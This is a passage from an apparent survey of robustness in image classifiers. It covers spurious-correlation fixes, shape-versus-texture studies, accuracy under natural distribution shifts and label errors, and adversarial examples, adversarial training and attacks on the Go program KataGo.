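*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) describes a method that needs much less computation. The last layer of an image classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, about two thousand numbers in this case. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a few hundred held-out pictures, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to 93%, slightly better than group-robust training achieved in their comparison. Average accuracy fell from 98% to 94%, because the background does help when the birds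 are where one expects them.

A last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers compute, so the network must already have been computing a good description of the bird but giving it too little weight. The model in the cow example similarly had access to the animal's shape but relied mostly on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried their method on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. A new last layer could often recover much of the information about the harder half of the picture, even when the network's answers had seemed not to depend on it.

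This makes the problem look less serious than it did at first, since reweighting a network's features is far easier than teaching it new ones. But the Waterbirds networks had first trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, so they may have learned what birds look like before they saw the misleading backgrounds. A network trained from scratch might have learned less that the method could recover. The method also needs pictures in which the spurious feature doesn't match the right answer, with labels for the groups, so someone must already know that the background is the problem.

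### Removing shortcuts nobody has labelled

A system cannot find its own shortcuts from the training data alone. As Alavi notes, two different worlds can produce exactly the same training data, with a different feature reliable in each. Any method for finding shortcuts therefore needs knowledge from outside that data. Alavi's method, PEEL, gets it from other AI models.

PEEL starts by comparing the pictures that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence with the training pictures it gets right most confidently. A second model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into guesses about the context, such as "the background is usually water". An image editor then changes only the suspected feature, and a validator model checks that the subject, such as a bird, is still intact. If these edits change the classifier's scores much more than irrelevant edits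 do, PEEL treats the feature as a shortcut and retrains the classifier on edited pictures in which the feature no longer correlates with the correct label. It repeats this process until no suspected feature noticeably changes the scores.

When Alavi supplied a library of the exact edits that match each benchmark's known shortcuts, PEEL used the classifier's mistakes to pick the right ones. It outperformed every group-label method it was compared with on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar test in which cars appear with misleading backgrounds and objects. With edits that AI models generated from scratch, PEEL improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits. The system therefore seems to need both to find the shortcut and to change that feature without altering others.

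Alavi's theory explains why removing one shortcut can make a classifier worse on some pictures, which researchers call the *Whac-a-Mole* effect. In his simplified model, each feature adds its strength to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it misleads, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the object has strength 4, the background 3 and a watermark 5. A picture with an ordinary background and a misleading watermark has a total of 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, so the classifier gets it right. Retraining the classifier to ignore backgrounds lowers the total to 4 − 5 = −1, and it gets the same picture wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. The total for the worst pictures, in which both the background and the watermark mislead, still rises from −4 to −1. Removing the watermark's influence first would have been better, because the total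 could then never fall below 4 − 3 = 1, and the classifier would get every group of pictures right while still using the background.

In simulations with simple models, these sums correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. If the editor accidentally turns a waterbird into a landbird and the validator lets the picture through with its old label, the model can fit all the data only by using something besides the bird, such as a remaining shortcut. In the simulations, one such edit among 1,000 otherwise perfect examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights made the model tolerate some errors again.

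### Texture, shape and silhouettes

Researchers have argued since 2018 about a shortcut less obvious than the background, the texture of the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues started the argument with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018; CNNs are convolutional networks). They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make hybrids, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people labelled the hybrids by shape almost every time, while four image classifiers tended to go by texture and called the cat an elephant.

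ResNet-50 chose the shape in about 22% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted what an object was. The same architecture, trained on these pictures, chose the shape about 81% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with Kayyam's claim in *CNNs Don’t See Shape* (2026) that the bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or altered pictures will not fix it. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues also made networks depend more on shape, by changing the training images to imitate how human sight develops.

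Hybrid pictures force a choice between two cues, though, so they show which cue a network prefers but not how much it needs either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original performance when they smoothed away the texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a finer grid of 36 squares reduced performance the most. People who saw the pictures for a fifth of a second showed a similar pattern, but did better than the network on the finer grid, keeping 76% of their accuracy.

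Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks don't depend strongly on texture. Their figures also suggest that ResNet-50 can recognise many objects from medium-sized pieces, such as an ear or a wheel, without information about how the pieces fit together. If so, it should do badly when it has only the overall outline.

A study in the journal *iScience* tested this in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They took 240 pictures in 48 everyday categories and altered them in several ways. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed its usual outline.

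None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Some of the errors were bizarre. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that were classified as a "crossword puzzle". The range of networks matters because the early texture experiments had covered only a handful of models, whose particular design could have explained the results.

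Another comparison found a similarly large gap. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, researchers put misleading textures on objects whose shape was visible only from the outline. Five leading networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People scored 87% when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture. The tests differed because the networks received no such instruction, but people's shape score was still higher than the networks' two scores combined.

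Some networks come closer to people. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made of the same patches in different arrangements. A model had to name both objects correctly, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. The best models were transformers, an architecture in which every patch of a picture can directly influence every other. They had learned from unlabelled or captioned pictures rather than from the class labels that ordinary ImageNet training uses. Kayyam may therefore be right that architecture matters, even if it is not the whole explanation.

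The amount of data also matters. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and more than a thousand models on recognising objects with fragmented outlines. People remained highly accurate even when little of the outline was left, while most models did barely better than chance. Only models trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance.

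## How much accuracy is lost under natural shifts

Silhouettes and hybrid pictures show which cues a network uses, but most systems will rarely be given such images. Researchers estimate how much accuracy networks lose in ordinary use by testing them on data that differ from the training distribution for everyday reasons, such as a new camera or a different hospital.

Many of these tests use ImageNet's categories, so networks trained on ImageNet can be tested without further training. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, made by altering existing pictures, from natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures from another source. The best-known synthetic test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ordinary test pictures. Natural tests include ObjectNet, which has unusual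 poses and settings, and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches (*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, 2026). Taori and colleagues ran 204 networks through 213 such tests and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often did not help with natural ones.

### A fresh ImageNet test set

The mildest shift is a new test set that resembles the old one as closely as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built one by following ImageNet's original procedure. They collected pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Crowd workers then marked which pictures in grids of 48 belonged to a given category. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who marked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also included pictures from the old test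 set, so those had selection frequencies too. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers chose ten new pictures with selection frequencies similar to those of the old ones, and removed any mislabelled pictures they noticed.

Accuracy on this new set, now called ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 points lower for a wide range of networks. The most accurate network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could not explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point.

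Overfitting to the old test set was a more plausible explanation. For years, researchers had kept whichever designs scored best on the same pictures, so the designs might have come to suit those pictures in particular. If so, the newest networks should have had the least to show for their progress on fresh pictures. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and their accuracies, in per cent, closely followed the line

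new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they instead chose the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, the networks did about two points better than on the old test. Choosing different correctly labelled pictures from the same pool could therefore change average accuracy by about 14 points.

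### Harder pictures, but for whom?

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers judging each picture, some confusing Flickr pictures will get a high selection frequency by luck and be matched with clearer pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

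Some of the drop also comes from pictures that fit several categories. A network that sees a desk with a laptop on it may answer "laptop" and be marked wrong because the official label is "desk". *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two or more valid labels for 48% of the new pictures. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), such pictures are more common in the new set, and this accounts for a substantial part of the drop.

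If the new pictures were harder for everyone, people should also do worse on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested this on themselves in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of them studied the 1,000 categories and then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set. Any valid label counted as correct, for both people and networks.

| | Old pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
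| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Highest-scoring person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All the networks lost between 5 and 8 points, while no person's score changed by more than one point. The best network scored higher than the lowest-scoring person on the old pictures but lower than the same person on the new ones. Each human score has a margin of error of one to two points, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in human accuracy, but probably not one as large as the networks'.

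These findings are compatible. The new pictures may be less typical of their categories, so crowd workers glancing at a grid pass over more of them, while trained people who look carefully can still name them. The networks' drop in accuracy would then be a real failure to generalise, although to harder examples. However, people have a lifetime of visual experience, so their scores show that the pictures are recognisable but not that people could have learned to recognise them from ImageNet alone.

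### New hospitals, cameras and countries

Accuracy can fall much further under shifts that arise in practical applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts of this kind in *WILDS*. One, Camelyon17, contains about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The network has to decide whether each image shows a tumour, and guessing would be right half the time. Networks were 93.2% accurate on new images from the hospitals in their training data, but only 70.3% on images from another hospital. Differences in how laboratories stain their slides are probably the main cause.

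Another dataset, iWildCam, contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. Networks are graded by macro F1, which combines the share of a species' photographs the network identifies with how often it is right when it names that species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The networks scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from cameras used in training and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras.

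A network may score lower in new places simply because the photographs from those places are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart whatever the software has trained on. The researchers therefore kept the test photographs the same and changed the training data. A network trained only on photographs from other countries scored 49.6%, but when they replaced some of those with photographs from the test countries, the score was 63.3%. This difference of almost 14 points must come from the training data.

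The wildlife result is also fairly reliable, because Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training or testing at random, so neither group should be much harder than the other. The tumour test used only one hospital, so it is less clear how much of that result comes from harder images. At that hospital, three training methods designed for distribution shift did no better than ordinary training.

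Koh and colleagues chose the datasets in WILDS because accuracy dropped by a large amount on them, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate a typical drop. They left out several others in which a real shift reduced accuracy only a little, including one that tested object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations.

### Accuracy on the line

The close relationship between old and new accuracy also appears outside ImageNet. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under a shift against its ordinary accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line after the researchers stretched the scales near 0% and 100%. Ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years than the training data.

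Changing the architecture, the training time or the number of training examples from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. Models trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fell on the same line as those trained on all of it. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy under the shift, but only by as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicted.

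Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, then

accuracy = Φ( (skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Undoing Φ on both test sets leaves two quantities that each rise in a straight line with skill, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line too. For example, suppose the new pictures are harder on average, and this lowers the number inside Φ by a third for every network. A network with 75% accuracy on the old pictures will get 63% on the new ones, while a network with 95% will get 91%. Better networks lose less in this model, even though the pictures have become harder by the same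 amount for all of them.

The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift does not always hold. Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% ordinary accuracy on Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy pictures, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. The relationship was also weaker for a different split of the wildlife photographs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

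### Effective robustness

Suppose one network falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. To separate resistance to the shift from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues define

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy the line predicts.

*GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists one version of CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, at 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 66.7 − 20.2 = 53.8% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 7 points. ResNet-152, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, scored 78.3% and 67.0%. The line predicts 66.7%, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points, although it was more accurate than CLIP on ImageNetV2.

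High effective robustness can also come with a loss of accuracy. Taori and colleagues scored networks on video by their worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring frames. Networks trained to resist deliberate perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test. But this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on the same test by 8.5 points.

### Tests for models trained on the web

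The best models trained on web images now stay accurate even on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, according to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025). But the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so these corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such models. Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures and another that breaks it into bent vertical lines.

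A large network classified undistorted pictures into 16 broad categories with 99.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% on mosaics, 51.2% on vertical lines and 24.6% on pictures partly covered by stickers. After further training on distorted pictures, it reached 80.6%, 93.6% and 67.4% respectively. The distorted pictures must therefore have kept enough information to classify most of them, though the retrained network may not have used the cues a person would.

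Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. The best model did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and much better on the other three, including stickers. However, people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A low score on these pictures therefore doesn't always reflect a weakness specific to networks. People remained well ahead on silhouettes in 2026, so the result does not extend to every strange picture. Models and people also tended to make different mistakes on the distorted pictures.

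### Wrong labels among the hard examples

As models approach a perfect score, their remaining errors depend more on the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. On pictures with a single labelled object and a correct original label, the best network was 96.9% accurate, so the ordinary ImageNet test is nearly solved too. All ten models they tested still did 1.3 to 9.8 points worse on toys, drawings and other stylised depictions.

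Researchers often make a test harder by keeping only the pictures that current models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so this method collects mislabelled pictures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet test pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those for which relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a harder test is supposed to find. These figures imply that the method keeps about a fifth of all mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones.

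Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 4% of the labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong, and almost 6% of those in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. They counted how often two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label, then subtracted the rate at which the models made the same mistake on ImageNet. This assumes that the distribution shift doesn't make shared mistakes more common. If it does, the method counts some real model errors as bad labels.

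Checking by hand avoids this problem. An annotator relabelled a sample of ImageNet-A for Guo without seeing the original labels, and estimated that 10% of those labels were wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A's creators had checked their pictures after filtering them, which may have removed many bad labels. In ImageNet-Hard, another test built from model failures, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Even so, using corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

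## Small changes that fool a network

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported them in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. For example, AlexNet classified the altered versions of a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches.

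Random changes do far less damage than changes chosen to fool the network. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with chosen changes that averaged about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Some changes that fool one network also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digits in half and trained one network on each half. They altered new digits to fool the first network, then enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The second network got 43% of these digits wrong, whereas random noise of the same size caused an error rate of only 2.7%. The weakness therefore can't come entirely from quirks of one training set.

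### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then adds ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by

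ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Let every weight be either 0.001 or −0.001, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The worst-case change in the score is then

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59.

If each input instead moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

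√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015.

The worst-case change is nearly 400 times as large as the random one. It is also large compared with ordinary differences between pictures' scores. If every value in the pictures were drawn at random between 0 and 1, their scores would typically differ from the average by only about 0.11. If the pictures had four times as many values and the weights stayed the same size, the random change would double but the worst-case change would quadruple.

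Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces, are roughly linear around any given picture. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates whether increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. A single step with ε at 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily, because the originals are almost entirely black and white.

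*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation by computing exactly where a network's straight pieces begin and end. A picture and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the network bent more often along the direction of the harmful change than along a random one, so the linear account is not literally true. The sum above can still explain why a chosen change is so much more powerful than a random one if the network's slope keeps roughly the same direction from one piece to the next.

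### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The linear account does not explain where the weights come from. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that many of these weights reflect real patterns in the data that people don't notice. They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the right label, and *robust* if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change allowed. Suppose a feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.2, it still averages 0.8 for cats and is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 3, the average for cats falls to −2, which points to "dog". The feature is then *non-robust*, even though it works well on unaltered pictures.

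To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They then picked a new class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They changed the pixels slightly until the network answered "cat", and relabelled the picture "cat". To a person, the resulting pictures looked wrongly labelled. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet.

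| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence because it might label every dog picture "cat", so a network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network must instead have learned from the tiny changes, which also occur as patterns in real photographs of cats.

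This would explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

Several researchers published objections. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the random version of the experiment is weaker than it looks, because changing a picture towards "cat" can also add a faint trace of robust features. A simple model that used only robust features, trained on the randomly relabelled pictures, got 23.5% of real test pictures right. With the fixed rule, the same kind of model scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leaked robust features cannot explain the result of the fixed-rule version.

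In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns by searching for changes that fool one network but not ten others. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored only 2.5% on ordinary pictures, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

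Adversarial examples can also arise when a network memorises wrong labels. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 nearly black or nearly white squares, a tenth of them randomly mislabelled. A simple rule could classify such squares correctly even after changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But once the network had memorised almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early prevented this.

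Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that a network without bugs would therefore still be vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that rely on useful patterns from those that rely on bugs, and calls blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

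### Every picture is close to every class

A more recent explanation is geometric. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network confidently classified the image as, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in.

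The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the method of measurement. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the figure was above 130,000 out of 150,528. Most of the images that these networks confidently classify as cats therefore look nothing like cats, and the sampled images did look like static.

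A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, in which a class is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072. A photograph of a dog is then only a small change away from the network's "cat" region, and from the region for every other class.

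They also compared 18 real networks and found that those with smaller class regions were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and training that makes networks robust might shrink the regions as a side effect. Even in the most robust networks, the regions extended in about 250 directions on average. Only the classes with the smallest regions, such as horses and deer, produced any samples that a person would recognise.

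Training CLIP on captioned pictures from the web did not remove the problem. The model's region for "a photo of a bedroom" extended in more than 135,000 directions, about as many as its region for a string of random letters.

### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is *adversarial training*. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small even after an attacker has changed each picture x by the most harmful allowed amount δ:

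minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of L(network(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct label and no pixel may change by more than ε. Each training step has two parts. The inner part searches for the maximum, typically by taking ten small steps that raise the loss and pulling any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit. The outer part then adjusts the parameters by gradient descent to lower the loss on the altered picture. The search makes each step about nine times as expensive as in ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

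Goodfellow and colleagues used a single-step version that needed less computation. It reduced their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. Adding training pictures close to the originals is therefore not enough. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so someone has to search for the pictures that the network gets wrong.

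Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 robust image classifiers on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, among classifiers for which the same architecture's accuracy after ordinary training was known. The smallest average loss was 4.0 points, on a version of the CIFAR-10 test that limits the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel.

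Ilyas and colleagues would expect some loss of accuracy, since adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that help on ordinary pictures. They describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior about which features to use. They also show that the loss is not inevitable in every problem. In one of their examples, ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile rule, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

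### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a learner needs more examples to resist an attacker than to classify ordinary inputs. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each picture has 10,000 values. Each value averages either 1 or −1 in the first class, and the opposite in the second. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to every value. The learner reverses the signs of all second-class examples, averages its training examples, and uses the result as its weights.

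With a single training example, each weight is mostly noise. The noise nearly cancels out over 10,000 values, so the learner still classifies more than 99.9% of new pictures correctly. But an attacker who can shift every value by 0.5 can make it misclassify almost all of them, because the attacker exploits the error in every weight at once. With 25 training examples, the errors in the weights are a fifth as large, and the learner classifies almost every altered picture correctly.

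Real networks need far more training data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training pictures, by using 300 million more made by image generators. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the network classified 74% of test pictures correctly, about three points above the previous record. They also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90%. To match people, the methods of the time would have needed about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

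Progress on this test has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of July 2026, which covers models published up to 2024, scores 75.3% under attack. It scores 93.6% on ordinary pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues selected four of the strongest robust networks on ImageNet. The best scored 79.7% on ordinary pictures and 62.3% under attack, with changes limited to 4/255.

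More data also brings slow gains when the changes are visible. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on pictures altered with overlaid coloured patterns, blur, changes of artistic style and similar effects. They measured how often a change turned a right answer into a wrong one. This rate was about 3 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. On their fitted line, it falls from about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million pictures to about 23% for one trained on 22 billion. Part of this drop may come from model size, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in size went with a drop of about 13 points.

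Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained networks on pictures covered with such patterns. The networks learned to cope with new pattern shapes but not new colours. Six people got more than 93% of the patterned pictures right, even when the patterns were strongest.

### Go programs that lose to unusual play

Game-playing programs can also have adversarial weaknesses. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any person. It learned mainly by playing against itself, which can supply as many games as its developers can afford to run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent steered games into unusual positions with circular groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged.

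KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind, and KataGo gradually became immune to the original opponent. But when the researchers trained the opponent further, it started winning again, although each gain in its win rate took more computation than against the earlier KataGo.

The developers kept adding positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new opponents still beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. One of them used a trick that did not involve circular groups. It won 91% of its games when KataGo explored 512 possible continuations before each move, but did less well when KataGo searched further ahead. A human expert could also learn to carry out the attacks.

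Retraining therefore helped more against the known trick than against new ones. Self-play produces a huge number of games, but they mostly contain positions that KataGo's own style leads to. Another million such games might include very few of the positions an opponent would use to exploit it.

### Do the same changes fool people?

Small changes can also fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several teams who found this, including Elsayed and colleagues (2018) and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023). Elsayed's team used ordinary networks to alter pictures, which fooled people only when they had limited time to look. The effect is stronger when the changes come from a network that has had adversarial training, and people may then choose the wrong category even when they can look for as long as they like.

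Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small test with pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would agree with the original label for only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the picture so much that the label no longer fit. These pictures are tiny, and a change of 8/255 to every pixel can turn a blurry horse into something else. A perfect score on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would therefore require a network to give some labels that people disagree with, so the gap between networks and people is smaller than the difference between 75% and 100% suggests.

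Reznik and colleagues tested whether a robust network whose pictures can fool people also recognises objects the way people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

Each of the four networks agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The four scores had to average 50%, because the two networks in each comparison always disagreed and exactly one of them matched the person's choice. No network was consistently closer to people than the others. The pictures were not simply ambiguous, because the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

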